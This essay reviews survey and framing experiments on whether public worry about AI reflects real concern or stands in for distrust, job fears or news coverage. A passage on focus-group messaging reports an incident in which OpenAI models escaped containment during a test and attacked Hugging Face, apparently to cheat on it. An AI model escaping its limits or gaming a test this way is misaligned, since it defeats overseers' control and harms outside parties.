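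The same applies even more strongly to trust in the technology. Respondents said whether they trusted robots and whether robots or AIs might harm them, which are nearly the same question. Palm and colleagues' study has a milder version of this problem. They found less concern among people who would give "the innovators of Silicon Valley" freedom to innovate (−0.17 per point) and more among people who think scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI (0.22 per point). People who are worried about AI have good reason to take the cautious side on both, so their worry could as easily be the cause of these opinions as the result.

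Research on feelings of powerlessness has the same problem. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 300 Americans. Worry about what AI would do to society had a correlation of 0.66 with feeling powerless and 0.55 with feeling a lack of control over one's life, which are among the highest figures for any suspected driver of worry. But the questions began with "because of AI", as in "because of AI, do you feel powerless?", so someone who says yes has already blamed AI. On the proxy view, people who feel powerless for other reasons come to fear AI. Testing this would require asking people how powerless they feel without mentioning AI. Most participants also didn't feel powerless because of AI, with an average of 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 7.

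Zhao and colleagues mainly studied conspiracy beliefs, meaning beliefs that malicious groups secretly plot to cause important events. They asked about five plots by humans who use AI and five by AI itself. Answers to the two sets correlated at 0.78, so people who believed in one kind of plot usually believed in the other. People who agreed with the statements also tended to see AI as a threat to society (a correlation of 0.63). But the scale also picks up some well-informed suspicion, so these correlations don't show that worry about AI is a form of paranoia. One of the ten statements was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly and infringe their privacy, and many civil liberties lawyers would agree with at least a weaker version of that.

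Circular questions can't show that distrust causes worry, but they don't support the proxy view either. Whether a company can control its systems is a question about AI, so if people who doubt that it can are more worried, their worry is at least consistent with something they believe about AI.

Even with better questions, AI could be a cause of distrust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment that treats trust in government as the outcome. Participants read about officials who use AI to process taxes, approve welfare benefits or assess risk in bail decisions. The researchers predicted that reading only about AI's benefits would increase trust. They expected less trust if the text also said that AI's decisions are hard to assess or contest, or that officials may come to depend on it. On that view, someone might distrust the government because AI rejected their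 welfare claim.

### Perceived risk and the choice of regulator

People who worry about AI and people who distrust companies or governments don't quite want the same policies, which suggests that worry and distrust are not the same thing. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation than people who saw it as more of an opportunity, by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale. People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher than those with low trust, but this difference was not statistically significant. Trust in government made no significant difference either.

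This result need not contradict Bullock and colleagues' finding that people with more trust in AI companies were less keen on a slowdown, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Someone who admires OpenAI can still agree that AI "requires regulation", but would find it harder to want the government to hold the company back. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about confidence in technology companies themselves, without the questions on safety and control that tie the American measure closely to risk.

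Both studies also controlled for perceived risk, which can hide the effect of distrust. If distrust makes people see more danger, and seeing danger makes them want rules, then distrust will appear to have no effect among people who see the same amount of danger. In the American data, trust in companies was associated with less support for banning advanced AI (a coefficient of −0.11), but the link disappeared when Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk (0.05, not significant). This result would be expected if distrust increased support for a ban by making people see more danger. But a single survey can't rule out the reverse, that seeing danger in AI made people distrust the companies that build it.

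Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which each participant compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, but chose proposals from governments only about 3 points more often than those from firms.

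People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly than others did, but they differed much less from others on who should write the rules. The preference for having government write them was stronger among people who distrusted technology firms and among those who trusted their own government. If worry about AI were mostly distrust of technology firms, the worried should have been especially eager to keep those firms from writing the rules. But they may distrust governments just as much, which would leave them with no preference between the two. The comparisons by trust were also exploratory, so they carry less weight than the results on perceived risk, which the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan.

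### When distrust is part of a risk model

Most risk models contain a step at which somebody fails to act well. A very simple one is

chance of harm = chance that AI could cause it × chance that the company lets it happen × chance that the government fails to stop it,

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have gone wrong. Take two people who both think it 50% likely that an AI system could do serious damage. One is confident in companies and regulators and puts the other two chances at 20% each, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%. The other distrusts both, puts the chances at 80%, and gets 32%. The second person has sixteen times as much to worry about, though the two agree completely about the technology.

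The second person's worry comes almost entirely from distrust, but it is still substantive, because proof that regulators had stopped a dangerous release should reduce it. A 25-year-old woman in Jones's survey reasoned similarly, writing that developing AI isn't inherently bad, but that a capitalistic and exploitative society will use it to make most people work for less or lose their jobs. She still somewhat supported developing AI. Chiang could fairly call her worry a fear of capitalism, but it is also a prediction about what will happen with AI.

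The best argument for calling distrust a proxy is that people may form it elsewhere and apply it to AI without thinking about AI itself. A man whose town officials supplied him with contaminated water and lied about it may come to fear vaccines, phone masts and AI. If he can't say what he expects an AI company to do wrong, his worry isn't about AI in any useful sense.

It can be reasonable, though, to let distrust from other areas affect views of AI. If regulators missed the dangers in banking, that is evidence about how they will handle AI, and probably better evidence than most people have about machine learning. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports how far Americans trusted various companies to develop AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Google scored 1.20 and Apple 1.19, but Facebook scored only 0.78. That difference is far too large to be chance,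 so people didn't apply one level of distrust to the whole industry. Few of them can have known much about Facebook's AI research, so they were probably judging the company by its social network. This spillover is reasonable if a company that is careless with personal data is likely to be careless with AI.

So distrust makes a worry a proxy only when it increases the worry without changing what the person expects companies or regulators to do about AI. Because the formula multiplies the chances, distrust should increase worry a lot among people who think AI could do serious damage and not at all among people who are sure it couldn't. A general bitterness about institutions should instead increase worry by about the same amount in both groups. Any survey that measures distrust and beliefs about AI's capabilities separately could test this, but none of the studies above reports doing so.

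Comparing different harms would also help. Distrust of AI companies is a reason to worry that they will release a system too early, but much less of a reason to worry that a criminal will use AI to imitate your grandson's voice on the phone. If distrust predicted both worries equally well, that would suggest spillover or a habit of giving high ratings. Palm and colleagues asked about several harms of each kind but combined them into one score, so their published results can't show whether distrust predicted some worries better than others.

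### Changing whose interests an AI serves

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing the idea of distrust as a premise. In three experiments, they randomly assigned participants to read that an AI system served either its users' interests or its owner's. The first experiment used ShopWise, which recommends products in a shopping app, and the second used ChatBanker, a bank's chatbot. Each had 400 American participants. The third used ShopWise again, with 400 Americans and 397 people in China. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they worried that such technology would cause something bad to happen to society.

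Worry was higher in all three experiments when the system served its owner. For ShopWise, it averaged 3.16 when the system served its owner and 2.82 otherwise, a gap small enough to be chance. The gaps were clear for ChatBanker (3.35 and 2.80) and in the third experiment (3.48 and 2.51). People worried less when they learned that the AI was on their side, as we would expect if their concern was substantive.

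The experiments don't show how much of the public's actual worry works this way. A shopping assistant is unlikely to frighten people much, and the averages were all below the middle of the scale. Participants who read that an app puts its developer's interests before theirs may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

These experiments also allow a rough check of the multiplication argument. Some participants read that the system could act without instructions from users, while others read that it needed them. An AI with bad aims should be more alarming if it can act alone, so the owner's interests should have mattered more for the independent version. Zhao and colleagues tested for this in participants' conspiracy beliefs and found no significant overall effect in any of the three experiments. That result fits a general suspicion slightly better than a worked-out risk model.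 The evidence is weak because groups of about 100 people are too small to detect a modest interaction, and a shop's recommendations can do only limited harm in either version.

Telling people whose interests the ShopWise app served explained 14% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs in China but only about 1% in the United States. The description also had a much smaller effect on how far Americans thought the app's interests matched its users'. Many of them may have assumed that an app works for its developer whatever anyone says. A reassuring message will fail with such people, even if their worry is entirely about AI, because they don't believe the messenger.

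A better experiment would vary the company and the oversight separately. Everyone would read about the same powerful system, but researchers would randomly assign whether Google or Facebook had built it and whether an independent inspector had examined it and could shut it down. If distrust is a premise, the inspector should reduce worry, most of all among people who distrust the company, and Facebook's name should matter less. If the name added just as much worry with the inspector as without, distrust would probably be spilling over, provided that participants believed in the inspector. The researchers would need to ask them whether they did.

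No published experiment seems to have named real developers and measured worry. Such an experiment would cost little more than the ones on ShopWise, and it could include a second question about a harm the company has no part in, such as a foreign government using its own AI to spread propaganda. If reading Facebook's name made people more afraid of foreign propaganda, that increase would not come from reasoning about who controls which system.

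## Experiments with news and risk messages

News is easier to test as a source of worry than job insecurity or distrust, because researchers can give people an article to read but can't easily change how secure their jobs are. In a framing experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their later answers. A clear effect shows that a message can change people's answers, but not that such messages are why people outside the experiment worry about AI.

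Nor does a framing experiment show that the change lasts. Suppose an alarming article raises concern by 0.3 points and someone reads one every week. If half of the effect survives each week, the articles add up to

0.3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.6 points.

If half of an article's effect disappears every day, less than 1% is left after a week, and the effects of separate articles don't add up to much. An experiment that ends after one session can't show whether the effect fades this quickly or lasts, and none of the experimenters below report following up with their participants.

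### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw either nothing or five headlines with short opening texts on one topic, which was existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

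Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's length. These increases are small, but participants read only five headlines. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase in the third experiment was 0.31, only about 3% of the scale's length.

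The 0.31 was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests their 69 preregistered hypotheses required.

The table shows what the same existential headlines did to ratings of AI's immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
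| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If catastrophic news distracted people from everyday harms, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the 0.18 remains significant after the correction. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. The p-value there implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance.

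Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and Gilardi repeats this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The evidence for this is less direct, because the study's ratings don't measure worry. Participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, but rated the impact of the two kinds about equally. Someone who is worried about a catastrophe but expects it in twenty years should still rate it unlikely within ten. The equal impact ratings are also hard to take literally, because a participant who gives biased hiring software an 8 can rate a catastrophe only two points higher.

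### Whether worries compete for attention

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses AI executives of using potential threats to shift attention away from current harm. The editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, wanted people to stop discussing a future doomsday and talk about the risks AI poses now. Both seem to assume that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about bias or misinformation.

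A person doesn't seem to have a fixed supply of worry. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised the rating for existential harm by 0.28 and the rating for immediate harm by 0.18, so the effect on harms the headlines didn't mention was about two-thirds as large. Worry about one danger of a technology usually adds to worry about its others, because a new reason to distrust the technology rarely makes its other dangers look smaller. When the paper came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

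But the design could not detect every kind of competition. Participants could raise all their ratings at once, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislature can pass only a limited number of laws in a session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Narayanan also doubts that distraction occurs in politics, because campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they are mostly unwilling to cooperate. This is one observer's impression of American politics, but the critics have not offered much better evidence for their side.

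The published studies also don't test for the reverse effect, where news about deepfakes and bias lowers concern about catastrophe. That effect may matter more to people who fear extinction. For example, a politician who has voted for a law on deepfakes may feel that they have dealt with AI.

### Articles about benefits and risks

Longer texts have moved opinion further than headlines. In their May 2024 survey, Palm and colleagues gave some Americans a mock news article of roughly 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. The risk article lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the benefit article raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 among those who read the risk article and rose by 0.24 among those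 who read the benefit article.

Palm and colleagues removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so no one was removed from it for this reason. If impatient people feel differently about AI, the article groups and the control group were no longer quite comparable. But this can't easily explain why the two articles moved people in opposite directions, because the same rule applied to both.

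The risk article also lowered trust in science by 0.22 points and increased support for the view that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI. So when a survey finds that people who distrust science worry more about AI, some of that distrust may come from what they have heard about AI.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta ran a similar experiment on 2,142 Americans with texts about energy. One text described how AI can save energy in buildings, and the other described how much electricity AI consumes. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average rating was 8.5. The text about saving energy raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the text about electricity use lowered it by 29.4.

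The negative text also lowered people's view of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, about a third as much. That could be a sensible inference, since emissions harm people. It also lowered their expectations for their own lives and work by nearly 6 points each, but those two results disappear without statistical controls. The positive text had no clear effect on any of the three. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text dealt mostly with heating and cooling technology, while the negative text was about AI in general, so the difference does not necessarily mean that bad news affects other views more than good news does.

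They also found that people who had read about energy-saving buildings became more willing to pay for a premium chatbot subscription. This is harder to defend as an inference, because efficient heating controls are no reason to buy a chatbot. Apparently a good impression of one kind of AI carried over to a quite different kind. The result may also be a fluke, since it was one of many secondary outcomes.

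Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so a careful reader had little reason to treat the two differently, and the result doesn't show that readers failed to weigh the evidence.

### Frightening words and pictures

Two experiments suggest that tone and imagery matter less than critics of AI coverage assume. If fear of AI spreads mainly through tone and imagery, changing them should change people's answers even when the facts stay the same.

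In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans reading packets about either chatbots' underlying models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets described the systems in human-like terms. For example, one version mentioned that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to views on responsibility, loss of control, jobs, safety testing or AI's effect on society. There could still be an effect too small to detect in this sample, or one that builds up over years of such language.

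The earlier experiment *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* combined short texts with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs. The pictures had no effect. A sentence warning that AI could end humanity slightly lowered support for developing AI, to 55%, compared with 59% after a sentence about social progress. Support was 58% among people who read neither sentence.

Hou and colleagues also had 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms of AI. Afterwards, the readers saw AI's overall effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the results are if opinions changed than if they didn't, were 147,324 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. On whether AI would replace human workers, the evidence favoured no change by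 a factor of seven.

That pattern suggests readers were responding to content, since a general scare should have made them more pessimistic about jobs too. But the researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so part of that drop may come from the change in questions. Evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, which is odd after a packet about catastrophic risks. The result on AI's effect on society is firmer because the question was identical both times. Even so, the analysis compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with a control group.

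### Messages that mobilize people

Campaigners need messages that make people act as well as convince them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to see which would be most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

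The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper is openly about how to mobilize the public for rules on AI. Their interest in the outcome doesn't seem to have produced this ranking, since they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act themselves. But they do have a reason to want a clear recommendation. The method also gives only relative scores, because someone who finds all four messages compelling must still mark one as the least compelling. One weak message can also lower a theme's average, and the average for mental health fell sharply because of a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real.

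People may believe a message about AI risk without acting on it, so low mobilizing power is not evidence of disbelief. Someone who is sure that AI could kill everyone may see no point in a petition, while someone who doesn't think AI very dangerous may sign one about schools. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, existential headlines did raise belief in existential harm. People evidently don't just shut out such messages, though Trippenbach and colleagues' theory about avoiding reminders of death might suggest they would. The message test also didn't require anyone to sign anything. A strategy built on jobs faces a serious problem, because people in focus groups who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

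Trippenbach and colleagues also offer a version of the proxy view, arguing that most people see AI as a prominent part of a "grievance complex" of social, technological and economic pressures rather than as a problem in itself. As evidence, they note that wealthier people are more optimistic about AI and also trust institutions more. The message test doesn't show whether this view is right, because messages about jobs should do well whether people resent the system or simply expect AI to take jobs.

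Their plan is to use concern about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This reverses the distraction theory, in which concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about everyday harms. The plan could work for a rule such as independent safety testing, which addresses both. It would work less well if voters who were promised job protection got a retraining scheme and lost interest.

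### The news and films people choose

*Artists or art thieves?* (2024), a survey of 1,035 Americans by Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, found that following technology news and watching science fiction both predicted support for AI image generators. This counts against the idea that films like *The Terminator* are what turned people against AI. But survey respondents, unlike participants in an experiment, chose what they watched, and people who already like technology probably watch more science fiction, which could hide a frightening effect of the films.

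Following the same people over time helps with this problem. In a national panel survey, Brewer and colleagues found that use of technology news predicted later changes in support for AI, while science fiction viewing did so only under certain conditions. Readers of technology news were also more likely to mention both standard stories about AI, one of social progress and the other of Pandora's box. So readers seem to get arguments on both sides from the news. A panel still can't rule out that people whose views were about to change had already begun to read more about technology.

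Jones's daily survey could show whether big news stories shift national opinion, though it reaches only about 11 people a day. If answers have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, comparing the 30 days before a story with the 30 days after gives a margin of error of about 0.26. Palm and colleagues' risk article lowered support by 0.67, and a story that affected everyone that much would be easy to detect. If only one American in three noticed the story, the average would fall by about 0.22, which the survey could miss.

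### When a change of mind is learning

A message teaches people something if it gives them a reason they didn't have before and they change their minds about as much as the reason deserves. It works by suggestion if it changes their answers in some other way, such as by putting them in a gloomy mood or hinting at what the researcher hopes to hear. The arithmetic of evidence makes the difference clearer:

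new odds = old odds × (how probable the news is if the danger is real ÷ how probable it is if the danger isn't).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems will be hard to contain, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then learn of an incident that is three times as probable if such systems are hard to contain as if they aren't. Their odds should rise to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Someone who had already heard about the incident should not change their estimate. A warning that its author would have given whether or not it was true is equally probable in both cases, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate either.

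This could explain what happened when the research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident. OpenAI's models had escaped containment during a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives too now found catastrophic risks plausible, where before these had sounded like conjecture.

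People who suspect executives of exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to attract investors have reason to discount their warnings, but a break-in at another company is harder to explain as marketing. Conservatives may therefore have been responding to better evidence. They may also have responded to the break-in because it was easy to picture, since people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture an example. The second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Engagious didn't assign people to scripts at random and was looking for a persuasive case for regulation, so the result is promising but doesn't reliably measure the effect of changing the script.

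Learning should also affect newcomers more than people who already know the arguments. This pattern appeared at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone and answered a moderator's objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who took a poll both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

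The median makes the shift look larger than it was. Respondents chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

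Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a good speaker can make people more confident in false claims. The least familiar attendees started with about the same estimates as the most familiar and ended with higher ones. If the event had only taught newcomers what the others already knew, there is no obvious reason why their estimates would end up higher. Perhaps the newcomers hadn't yet heard the best objections. This is weak evidence either way, because there were so few experts and people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event.

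The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The comparison had no control group and left out about half of the roughly 180 people present. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.

Real incidents allow a more demanding test because they differ in how much they reveal about AI. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complaining that people lump the summer's incidents together. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment. Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and Britain's AI Security Institute had done so on purpose. All of these cases are evidence of poor monitoring, but the OpenAI case is much better evidence that AI systems can break out of the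 limits engineers set. Readers who learn from the news should therefore worry more about loss of control after reading about OpenAI than after reading about the institute. If both stories raise that worry equally, readers are probably responding to the idea of an escaped AI without taking in how it got out.

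## Experiments on the threat to jobs

Job insecurity is the most popular alternative explanation for worry about AI, and researchers can test it by changing how threatened people's jobs seem. The crossover prediction is that if job insecurity drives concern about AI in general, a more vivid or imminent threat to jobs should also make people worry more about AI risks unrelated to work, such as engineered plagues or systems that resist shutdown. A correlation between fear of unemployment and worry about AI can't test this prediction, because general fearfulness could cause both.

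Even a clear crossover could be read two ways. An accountant who hears that AI can do their work also learns that AI is more capable than they thought, and a more capable AI could write better scams and be harder to control. Someone who reasons like this has a substantive concern. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the threat to the job without changing what people believe AI can do. They could show every accountant the same film of AI preparing tax returns, then tell a random half that the law will still require a human to do the work. If the unprotected half worried more about plagues, it would be hard to find a good reason for the difference.

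Such an experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose a message raises worry about jobs by 0.2 standard deviations and half of that carries over to plagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining 0.1, the researchers would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people in each group.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 American adults responded to forecasts of when AI would threaten jobs. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no forecast.

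The forecasts had little effect. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecast groups combined were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern. Support for job retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation stayed the same. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that people hardly changed their estimates of when job losses would occur, and that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

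If people feared for their own jobs, the 2026 forecast should have alarmed them most, since a 35-year-old in the study would be 71 in 2060 and probably retired. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable. The difference between the dates may also be due to chance. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on a comparison is about 0.11 standard deviations, so three forecasts with the same small effect could easily produce one significant result and two that narrowly miss significance.

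People who ignored the 2026 forecast have been right about jobs so far. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) rules out effects of more than 2% on Danish workers' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. But participants could also have believed the forecast without wanting a basic income, so their unchanged policy views don't show that their worry was shallow. In three experiments covered by the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), Zhang likewise found that telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

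### Statements from an invented politician

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run from October 10 to November 4, 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Before the experimental part, 66% of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected an increase.

Participants then read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions because of automation and AI, and promised to protect workers. This statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64%, and the share who mentioned job losses as an argument by 12.1 points. The optimistic statement lowered these shares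 by 2.6 and 2.9 points, respectively.

Some of the 12.1 points may come from participants repeating what they had just read. They couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, and a few moments later they had to write down two arguments for or against intervention, so those who had read about job losses already had an argument ready. But the effects were roughly twice as large among people who made fewer than three mistakes on those questions, so careless reading may have hidden part of the real effect.

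The pessimistic statement didn't make people more afraid for themselves. Participants in all the groups gave similar estimates of the chance that they would lose their own job to automation or AI within five years. So the experiment changed what people said about jobs in general but not their personal insecurity, which is what proxy explanations usually refer to.

Older people's reactions suggest the same thing. Among those over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign a pessimistic petition by 7.7 points, compared with 0.4 points among people under 35. Most people over 65 have no job to lose, so they may have been thinking of their children or the country. But Battiston and colleagues compared many subgroups, so this large effect could be due to chance.

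Unlike the experiments with news articles, this one had a follow-up. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 5 points. The follow-up would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if all of it had lasted, but could have missed an effect half that size.

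### From 43% to 3%

About 43% of the participants said they would sign one of three petitions about automation and AI on Change.org, but only about 3% did. This is the best available evidence on how much stated concern about AI and jobs turns into action.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 40% were lying. The polling company did not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so it appeared only on the survey's last screen. By then people had finished the job they were being paid for. To sign, they had to click the link, go to another website and support the petition in public. If each of those steps lost 60% of the people who reached it, the result would be

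0.43 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03.

Everyone in this calculation is sincere, but someone who gives up because of an extra click can't have cared very much about the petition. AI's low place among voters' priorities fits this. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a commentary, argues that anxiety is a long way from concrete demands, and that even after a year of constant news about AI, it was not among the 20 issues most important to Americans.

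Worried people were also more likely than enthusiasts to follow through. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. In the control group, 16% had said they would sign the balanced petition, 17% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. If the control group's intentions were typical of everyone's, roughly 10% of the people who picked the balanced petition went on to sign it, compared with 6% for the pessimistic petition and 3% for the optimistic one. The gap between intending to sign and signing is therefore mostly due to how people treat online petitions, and is no special reason to doubt people who say AI worries them.

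Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but only two of the three statements they tested did so. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The pessimistic one had no significant effect on willingness to sign, even though it made people want more intervention. Perhaps the people it persuaded thought that intervention was the politicians' job.

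### Worry without technical knowledge

Only 24% of the control group chose the correct answer, that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction. The other two options were that they follow predefined rules or that they have a form of intelligence that replicates how the brain works. Random guessing would have produced 33%, so people were drawn to a wrong answer, even though a correct one could earn them half a dollar or half a euro.

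This doesn't make their worry a proxy, because a person can have good grounds to expect a harm from AI without knowing how the software works. A translator who has seen clients switch to ChatGPT knows something important about the threat to translators, whatever they believe about how it works. Knowing the right answer also doesn't help much in predicting job losses. Economists who know that language models predict text disagree about how many people the models will put out of work.

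Many people also have a fairly detailed economic theory of AI. According to *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought that AI replaces workers' skills, lowers employment and wages, harms consumers and benefits only firms. They also tended to favour taxing and regulating AI, which is consistent with this theory. But they favoured restrictions on immigration too, so some of them may see any new competition for jobs as a threat, whether it comes from AI or from immigrants.

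Mistaken beliefs can still inflate a substantive worry. Most participants in Battiston and colleagues' survey overestimated how many industrial robots their country has, and people who do so may also overestimate the threat to factory jobs. Researchers can test this by correcting the mistake and seeing whether the worry falls. A bigger problem is that some of the 66% who expected job losses may have had no opinion until the researchers asked for a number. When participants described AI's effects on jobs in their own words, 37% were pessimistic and about 30% didn't know or gave an unclassifiable answer.

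### Restricting AI or compensating workers

General statements may be a poor substitute for a threat to a person's own work. In an unpublished 2025 manuscript that Battiston and colleagues summarize, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for measures that hold the technology back, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) cites a similar result from a 2022 study by Gallego and colleagues, in which people who read about technological risks became more supportive of slowing technological change but not of compensating workers.

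If fear of AI is fear of capitalism, as Chiang argued, people who see a machine do their job should want a welfare state like Denmark's. These people wanted less automation instead. That counts against Chiang's argument but doesn't refute it. They may have thought a tax on automation was easier to get than generous benefits, or they may have liked their jobs. Support for redistribution can also rise for reasons unrelated to fear. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, all three statements raised it slightly, including the statement that there would be more jobs.

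Political candidates' promises to protect workers also win less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring (moving jobs abroad), according to Battiston and colleagues' summary of *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024). If AI were just a convenient target for economic anger, one would expect promises to protect workers from it to win about as much support as promises about offshoring.

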